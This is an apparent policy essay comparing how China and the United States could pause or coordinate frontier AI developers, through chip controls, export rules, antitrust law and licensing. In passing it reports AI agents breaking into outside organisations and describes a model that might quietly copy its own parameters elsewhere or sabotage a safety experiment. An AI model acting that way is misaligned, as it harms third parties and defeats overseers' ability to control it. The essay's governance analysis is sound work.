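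If Zhang is right, a Chinese laboratory that lost control of a model and caused visible damage might face a crackdown within days, as would, probably, its competitors. This would be valuable if the first serious failure is a warning that people survive, but much less so if it can't be reversed. The safety case for favouring China therefore depends on officials acting firmly while the industry still looks like a success, which by her account is when they are least likely to.

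### Chips, deals and people

Beijing has been more willing to restrict the inputs to AI development, sometimes hurting its own companies. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. According to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, he later said that Beijing had broadly refused to let companies buy them because "they want to develop their own". Reuters had reported conditional approval for a few large buyers in January 2026, so the refusal may not have been complete. Beijing imposes such restrictions partly through informal instructions. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, and two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with state money had to use Chinese chips.

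The refusal is the best evidence for SoerenMind's second premise. The Chinese government kept its laboratories from buying hardware that Washington was willing to sell, even though they were short of computing power and behind their American rivals. A pause would also require limiting everyone's computing power. However, the government's aim was to create customers for Chinese chipmakers, and laboratories still had rented and smuggled chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a US congressional committee that smuggling and overseas computing were among the likely reasons that Chinese laboratories had stayed close behind (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Smuggling is mainly a failure of American enforcement, but it also suggests that companies would get around a Chinese limit on chips if they wanted the chips badly enough.

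The Manus case tested whether China could control an AI company that had moved abroad. Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore without asking for approval. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators opened an investigation in January, summoned the two co-founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the purchase.

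Many people doubted that Beijing could undo Meta's purchase of Manus. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a finished deal was hard to unwind and that the order was more of a warning (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Meta had already built the technology into its products. Yet by June it had cut its operational and data ties with the start-up (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*), and in August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*). Beijing had reversed an American company's completed purchase of a Singaporean one, helped by the fact that the two people who mattered most were in China and couldn't leave.

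Travel controls have since spread to the rest of the industry. Government agencies have told some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they need approval before going abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that in September 2026 China also introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to "industrial or technological security". Later that month officials extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg.

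These controls exist to prevent leaks, and they may push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers. They also show that the state is working out which individuals do the most important work, which a government would need to know to enforce a pause.

Chinese labour law also restrains the use of AI. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a map-data worker whose employer had replaced him with AI. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and didn't entitle it to end his contract. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou ruled for a quality-control worker who had lost his job after refusing a transfer with 40 per cent less pay. Such rulings aren't binding precedents in China, but officials publicise them to show employers what to expect. Pravda.Ru's *China integrates job loss risk assessment into mandatory licensing*, a weak source,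 describes guidance from November that would make companies give notice before replacing workers with AI. The rulings and guidance may reduce demand for AI a little by making it less profitable to install, but they don't limit what DeepSeek or Moonshot may train.

### Steering the money

China launched a comprehensive plan for its AI industry in 2017, but when ChatGPT appeared five years later, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough hadn't happened in China, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Planning has worked better for hardware. Chan cites figures showing that Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and that Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 per cent in 2025. American export controls caused much of this shift by cutting off Nvidia's best products, but Beijing also contributed money and orders. Huawei now coordinates a network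 of chip factories and equipment makers, and a new national venture fund has $138 billion to guide into areas such as robotics.

The chip programme shows that the state can get private companies to cooperate on a national goal, but it is weak evidence that the state could do the same with AI labs. A chip designer needs a factory, and the factory needs machines, so each firm in Huawei's network profits when the others do well. DeepSeek and Moonshot sell competing products, so each benefits when the other is delayed.

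Competition among the provinces has been harder to control. After ChatGPT's release, local governments and investors rushed to build data centres for AI. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that China had announced more than 500 such projects in two years and that, by some Chinese estimates, up to 80 per cent of the new computing power was idle. That July, Xi publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His complaint about duplicated projects suggests that the central plan influences local officials less than their prospects of promotion, which depend partly on growth in their own territory.

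Political scientists call this problem fragmented authoritarianism. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed the idea in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of large energy projects. Ministries and provinces have the same formal rank, so neither can give the other binding orders, and projects move forward by bargaining unless the top leaders step in. Authority over AI is similarly split. The CAC reviews models, the industry ministry writes technical standards, the commerce ministry controls exports, the NDRC handles investment, and the provinces have their own funds and data centres. Several agencies worked together in the Manus case, but they all wanted to keep the company's technology in China. A pause would set the agencies concerned with security against those responsible for growth.

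China's AI developers compete at least as hard as its provinces. In May 2024 DeepSeek launched a model priced so low that its rivals had to respond. Within weeks Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 per cent, and Baidu made two models free. Over the Lunar New Year of 2026 Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan for gifts and discounts to attract people to its Qwen app. Beijing has campaigned since 2024 against ruinous competition, which it calls involution, and the market regulator has repeatedly summoned the big platforms to tell them to compete less aggressively. It summoned them over food delivery in May and July 2025, but the price war continued.

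The chatbot price war shows how closely matched these companies are. With at least half a dozen near-equal rivals, China has a large need for internal coordination, but its regulators couldn't quickly get some of the same companies to stop subsidising meals. A government might reasonably tolerate a chatbot price war, since cheap chatbots benefit customers and aren't dangerous in themselves.

### New rules for frontier models

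During 2026 the state turned its attention to the most capable models. The newest measure with any legal force is Announcement No. 48, which the ministries of commerce and science issued on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a second guide by the same Beijing lawyers, lists six of the AI technologies as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

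The core technology of a large model could need a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or meets the draft's test for a world-leading system. Core technology includes the model's parameters, saved versions from important points in training, source code and training methods. The prohibited list includes AI that generates malicious code and models trained on the most sensitive class of state data.

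Most of this is still a draft. The comment period ended on 15 November, but exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, including transfers already under way, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). The draft is also lenient toward industry. The announcement does not limit what laboratories may train in China. Publishing a model openly would qualify for an automatic licence, and selling access to a restricted model online would fall outside the controls, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, printed in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu months earlier, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

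Even so, it seems to have changed how companies behave. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking abilities. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba did not release the parameters of its newest flagship Qwen model, so outsiders can't download the full version and modify it.

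This is the closest China's developers have come to slowing down together. Several direct rivals weakened the same capability within a short time, after the government signalled what it wanted and before any ban took effect. But each company changed its own product, and there is no sign that they agreed on a common limit or checked one another. A developer can also weaken the hacking skills of a model's public version while keeping them at full strength in the version its own staff use. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for keeping its model closed.

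Rules aimed directly at loss of control are less developed. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), regulators included the danger in a safety framework in 2024 and described it more sharply in 2025, writing that an AI might copy itself and seek power after a sudden leap in intelligence. Guidelines from May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI laboratories in the United States. China hasn't proposed this for its own laboratories, though its standards let developers commission outside assessments. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have also begun to build a safety benchmark for large models, but the concerns it mentions are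 data leaks and false answers.

On 3 November an NDRC official said that the agency was speeding up legislation covering AI from development to operation, and that developers must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities (Báo Mới, *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*). Rules about development could close the gap in the filing system, and disclosure to a regulator would be a first step towards sharing safety information. The official also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to lighten the burden on companies.

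Writing a binding standard takes time. In December the industry ministry asked for comments on whether to develop a mandatory ethics standard that would stop humanoid robots from encouraging emotional dependence, a step that comes before drafting (Global Times, *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, 2026). China doesn't appear to have taken even this step toward a standard on loss of control over a frontier model.

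### Could Beijing order a pause?

China has twice stopped a whole digital industry, with different results. From July 2021 to April 2022, the regulator approved no new video games, and every studio had to hold back its domestic launches. The studios kept developing games and released some of them abroad. A freeze on filings for new AI models would presumably also keep new products from the public while training continued.

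China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because the government was trying to stop computers from running. China's share of the world's mining fell from over 40 per cent that spring to zero in July, according to estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By September it was back to about 22 per cent. The centre suspected that many miners had never stopped and had hidden their location for a while. A frontier training run would be much harder to hide, since it needs thousands of advanced chips in a few large buildings. But AI companies would be richer than the miners, and local officials might be more eager to protect them.

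Inspectors would need to know what each large cluster was computing to check that everyone had paused, and there is little public evidence that Chinese regulators can do this. They would also have to judge which research to allow, since a laboratory could describe almost any experiment as safety work. The idea still deserves consideration, because Beijing has rarely had reason to build such an inspectorate. It has the legal authority, knows who the important researchers are and can threaten any company that disobeys. If Xi personally ordered a pause of a few months, most of the large laboratories would probably comply at first. Keeping it going for a year would be harder, because American companies would be advancing and each Chinese laboratory would suspect the others of breaking it.

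Sharing safety work looks easier, since Chinese laboratories already share a great deal without a government order. They publish technical reports and model parameters, and Z.ai has adopted an efficient design that DeepSeek invented, according to Chan. But most of what they share is methods for making models cheaper and more capable. Laboratories have less reason to publish the incidents and failed tests that would help others avoid an accident, because these embarrass the company and attract regulators. The NDRC's disclosure rules would be most useful here, if officials passed the reports on rather than punishing laboratories for them.

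Beijing's hold over the laboratories also depends on where their chips are. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that run in China (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Chinese inspectors can visit a Huawei cluster in Guizhou but have no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia. If the American restrictions of November 2026 drive Chinese developers out of foreign data centres and onto Huawei's chips, they will slow those developers down but also make them easier for Beijing to control.

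## Can the United States coordinate its AI developers?

The US government has fewer tools than China's for controlling AI developers, and in 2026 it chose not to use most of them. No federal agency has to approve a model before its release. The government supplies little of the money that developers spend, and companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could be taken to court. But by December, the heads of several leading companies were publicly asking for rules or shared limits.

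### Stopping a product

American regulators can stop a dangerous product quickly when its maker needs a permit. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Within days, the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. General-purpose AI models need no such permit, so an official who wanted to keep one off the market would have to find a law that it violated.

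Even a law aimed at one product may not be enough. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the market, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Trump then delayed enforcement for a year, until a deal went through. By contrast, Meta was out of Manus about four months after Beijing ordered it to leave.

The closest thing to a federal check on new models is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful models 30 days before their release. An earlier version allowed 90 days, but Trump cancelled the signing hours before it was due because he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead, according to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*.

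The binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are transparency laws, and Anthropic supported all three. As Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the idea is that developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that lawmakers can later write stricter rules based on better evidence. California's law has been in force since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial amount compared with the cost of training a frontier model. New York's takes effect in January 2027.

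Disclosure can also become a formality. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California alongside its own safety policy, and concludes that companies will file one document for the law and keep another "for real" if they have to. This is harsh on Anthropic, which published both, but it is a fair warning about developers with less interest in safety.

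### Money and emergency powers

Washington has recently become more willing to steer investment in chips. Congress set aside $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies in 2022, and in August 2025 the government turned grants to Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent. For AI models, the government is mostly a customer, and a small one. The Pentagon's budget request for AI was $1.8 billion in 2024, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Threatening to cancel contracts therefore gives officials limited influence over how fast a company trains its next model. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 encouraged faster development instead, by speeding up data-centre construction and discouraging state regulation.

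The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the strongest emergency power that might apply. It lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of private ones and lets agencies demand information from industry. Joe Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs, but Donald Trump revoked that executive order on his first day back in office. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models.

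These powers let the government get more out of a company or learn what it is doing. In theory, an administration could also delay commercial training runs by placing priority orders for large amounts of computing time, perhaps for safety tests. No president has tried this, and the courts might not allow it. In 1952 the Supreme Court made Harry Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because no law gave him the power to take them.

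### Can rivals legally slow down together?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, normally including agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

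The risk depends on the design. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. The scheme has four versions.

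| Version | What holds the developers to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still halts another's work |
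| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None |

A pause would need commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating to hold, but a plaintiff would use these same features to prove an illegal agreement, as Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Arguing that a pause is needed for safety may not help. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

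A court might see frontier AI differently, since most of the people at risk are not the developers' customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider how much a lawsuit could cost. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their damages, and the Justice Department can't stop them or state attorneys general from suing, even if it has no objection itself.

This danger became concrete in September 2026, when a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, as AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. The companies' leaders had said publicly that AI should advance more slowly. The suit may well fail, because expressing approval of a rival's essay does not create a contract. But it still gives every company a reason to keep its statements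 vague.

Sharing safety work carries much less legal risk than a joint pause. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and exchanges of incident reports. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Google and Meta and which has an agreement to share information. Antitrust law therefore gives developers little reason to keep safety findings secret, although it is a good explanation for the lack of a joint pause.

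### What the companies did in 2026

In February Anthropic weakened the best-known promise to pause AI development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 dropped that commitment for cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race models predict this behavior from a developer with a close rival, and the change made Anthropic's caution depend on what other companies did. In June the company offered to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it, but nobody accepted.

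The pauses that did happen came after accidents. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its own models had broken into outside organisations. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause in the training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Each company acted alone and decided for itself when to resume.

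Employees at AI companies also signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) linked to it in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then negotiate with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first of these. He wrote that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

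Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Such agreement among bitter rivals is unusual, but it required little of them, because none promised to slow down by any particular amount. Even the more concrete commitment on evaluators has proved difficult to carry out. thezvi reports that the evaluators don't have full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

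Trump refused that month to slow AI development, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. This was the year's most important joint step because it included all five main American developers, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It covers how companies supervise themselves and doesn't commit them to a common pace of development.

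The companies soon moved at different speeds. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and says no security incident prompted the delay. It also bars each new frontier model from research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work, and has moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

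Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would have lost it half its lead. He also estimates that the American lead over China is no more than six to 12 months in most cases, which overlaps with the four to nine months measured in 2026.

Whether the domestic race is the main problem depends partly on how close the leading American companies are to each other. In the extended race model, with the enmities used earlier (0.25 for an American rival and 0.8 for a Chinese one) and a Chinese rival four to nine months behind, the American rival constrains the leader more than the Chinese one does only if it is within about one to three months of the leader. That may often be true, but if the gap is wider, coordinating American companies would add no safety until the lead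 over China grew. The enmities are guesses, so this shows only that either rival could be the greater constraint.

On 30 November Amodei followed up by asking for legislation. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that there was "no path forward without regulation". These statements all appeared within a few days. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws. The industry is partly responsible for that. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda".

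### Would safety rules cost America its lead?

Opponents of regulation have used this argument for years. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates the cost of complying with California's and New York's AI safety laws and a proposed federal one. These mostly require developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic abilities. Two nonprofits that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets that he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work, a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6, which he puts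 at $25 billion or more. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the figure about ten times higher, or 1 per cent of the training cost. He adds another 1 per cent for the rules that he expected campaigners to seek next, such as outside audits.

Alexander puts America's advantage over China in computing power at ten to one, and believes that this is worth one to two years. If safety tests raise a company's costs by 2 per cent and its budget is fixed, the advantage falls to about 9.8 to one, which on his scale is a loss of three to six days. He also cites an estimate that selling China advanced chips could cut the advantage to about two to one, a loss of eight to 17 months on the same scale. On these numbers, someone who opposes safety tests because of China but supports selling it chips is trying to avoid a small loss while accepting a much larger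 one.

The estimate is rough, based on a few conversations and some guesses about budgets. Alexander acknowledges that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might eventually be ten such rules. In that case, the rules would at least double the cost of training and take roughly four to seven months, which is most of the lead measured in 2026. The estimate is also a percentage of a giant company's training budget, so it says little about the burden on smaller ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's proposals impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models can't. For a developer with $250 million to spend, the same $25 million of tests would take a tenth of the budget. A rule that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would avoid most of this problem.

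The bigger weakness is that the proposals have changed. Alexander estimated the burden of paperwork and tests, while Amodei now wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build the next one. A company could keep working with its older models during the wait, so the time lost depends on how much better the new one is at research. If the new model sped up the work by a fifth, a 90-day wait would set the company back 15 days, because it could have done the same work in 75. If the new model doubled the speed, the company would lose 45 days. Three such models a year would delay it by more than four months, enough to erase a short lead.

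The rule would therefore slow American developers only slightly until AI contributes a lot to its own development. It would then slow them much more, but the extra time would also be most valuable for safety. Chinese developers might slow down too, if they rely on copying American models. A test before release, like the one in Trump's order, need not slow development in the same way, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the current one.

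China's experience is good evidence that a country can check models before release and still compete, but weak evidence about limits on development itself. Sheehan notes that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up during that time, although some companies waited months for approval in 2023 and others gave up on offering generative AI to the public. He doesn't think regulation caused the later success, and credits talent, engineering and rules that officials adjusted as they learned. But China was catching up rather than leading, and its rules didn't restrict most training.

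Some rules could lengthen America's lead over China. California's law makes large developers disclose how they protect their models from theft, and Alexander suggests that tracking the location of chips would make smuggling harder as well as help enforce a pause. He thinks it is too early to know whether safety regulation would slow America down relative to China. That seems right for the existing state laws, but a long mandatory wait that bound only American companies would very probably shorten the lead.

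### What would make coordination easier?

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but the main bill so far is too narrow to permit a pause. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed an exemption in July 2026 for laboratories that share information about threats. Felstead suggests amending the law that protects joint research, which currently excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment would allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers.

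Many competition experts distrust the idea of an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one a ruse. Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into the subject, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, called timely. Guidance would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but the September lawsuit shows why that isn't enough.

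Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which has received less attention, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A president would have to determine that there is a threat to national defence, and it is unclear whether the courts would accept an agreement to produce less under an Act meant to secure supplies. But using Section 708 wouldn't require a new law, and government officials would attend the meetings to check that the companies discussed only safety.

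Licensing would go further, because companies that slow down under a legal requirement aren't conspiring. In June Amodei proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Large models would have to pass outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block those that failed. By November he was also asking for speed limits on AI that improves itself, though he still rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think this is too weak and have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

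The companies asking for licences would also gain from them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of their fears are genuine, but that they are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture. In several of the race models, fewer competitors make the race safer, so the effect he objects to might reduce accidents even as it raised prices and concentrated power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, asks who would control the officials who could switch a company off. In the United States, courts would provide some of that control, though companies could also use appeals to delay a stop order.

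How well licensing works depends on the inspectors. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two of the aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the model in March 2019, two days after China did.

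## Would a government that can control its developers use that control for safety?

China grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, but the decision was easier for China because Boeing is an American company. With AI, Chinese officials would have to stop firms they regard as national champions. Their control over those firms makes AI safer only if they want to use it for safety and learn of the danger in time.

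### A party that fears usurpers

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave a cynical reason to expect caution from China's leaders in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said they are very afraid that somebody, whether a foreign enemy or a rival inside the party, will use AI to take power from it. They therefore care as much about having a way to stop everything as about the AI itself. Shih pointed to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology. By Shih's summary, Ding said that China can't go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. Shih expected the party to place a team in every agency and company using advanced AI, with the power to halt it. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek already had such a team, because every major Chinese internet company has one.

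Chinese leaders would have reason to guard against AI takeover even if they cared only about power, because an AI with goals of its own would be one more threat to their rule. American officials wouldn't want to lose control either, but they don't habitually treat a successful company as a threat to the state.

The argument is much weaker on what would make anyone use the brakes. When Patel asked, Shih gave the example of material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, spreading faster than the censors could contain it. A team looking for that monitors what reaches the public, so it would not notice an AI that quietly copied its own parameters to another data centre or sabotaged a safety experiment.

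Even if DeepSeek's team exists, it could switch off only the company's own servers. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the defining features of open-weight models. A government preoccupied with being able to stop AI systems would presumably be reluctant to let its best companies publish their models, yet China's draft export rules would license open publication automatically.

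Fear also pushes the party to go faster. Shih told Patel that beating the United States is very important to Xi personally, and that the state would spend heavily on AI and help DeepSeek find chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that China's new five-year plan lists AI first among "frontier" technologies, ahead of quantum computing. A party that fears being overthrown at home is likely to fear American dominance too. In the race models, that kind of enmity tempts a follower to take risks.

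Someone who favours Chinese leadership could reasonably reply that a country's behaviour while it is behind is weak evidence of what it would do in the lead. Beijing has already accepted slower progress by refusing Nvidia's chips, but it did so to become self-sufficient, which is part of winning the race. Better evidence that it would put safety first would be an order to delay a leading Chinese model because it might escape control, and there is no public case of such an order.

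Shih also said that the party almost always puts protecting itself and its tools before technical considerations. During the pandemic, he said, experts told the government that American mRNA vaccines were better. Officials believed them but allowed only domestic vaccines on the mainland, to help Chinese drug companies. DeepSeek and Huawei may now be tools that the party would protect in the same way.

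### Safety or loyalty?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for everything from preventing accidents to suppressing dissent. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of what the state calls safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. An official who sincerely promises "AI safety" may therefore mean preventing chatbots from criticising Xi.

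The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that tests AI models, found that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values. It also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority but wanted it monitored over the long term, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the Shanghai AI conference that July, likewise found that regulators focused more on political content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

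This was changing during 2026. China's main AI standards body set up a working group on AI safety, and CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark (*AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety). The newsletter also reported that the AI regulator drew attention in September to loss of control and to AI's role in biological threats, and that ByteDance had a new safety department. Chinese leaders would very probably act against an AI takeover that they saw coming. There is less evidence that they would make large sacrifices to prevent one that their advisers considered unlikely.

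### How bad news reaches the top

An official in an authoritarian system depends on superiors for promotion, and an accident under his supervision counts against him. If he hides it, no free press or opposition party is likely to expose him, and the problem may go away. His superior has the same incentive to hide it, so the leader may have complete authority without knowing that he needs to use it.

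The Chernobyl disaster shows how secrecy can turn a known flaw into a catastrophe. Soviet designers learned in 1983 that inserting the control rods in Chernobyl's type of reactor could briefly increase its power. Nobody properly warned the plant's operators, who pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986 and set off the explosion. The government said nothing in public for almost three days, until after a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. The failure to warn the operators matters more for AI than the delayed announcement, because if one laboratory conceals a failed test, others may repeat it without knowing the danger.

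China had tried to solve this problem after the SARS epidemic of 2003 by building a system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to Beijing. But in Wuhan, local officials made hospitals clear cases with them first. The ophthalmologist Li Wenliang warned other doctors in a private chat on 30 December 2019, and four days later the police made him sign a reprimand for spreading rumours. Senior health officials privately discussed the danger on 14 January, according to documents AP later obtained. The central government confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, three days later. Beijing had as much power to act as SoerenMind supposed, but did not use it until about three weeks after Li's warning.

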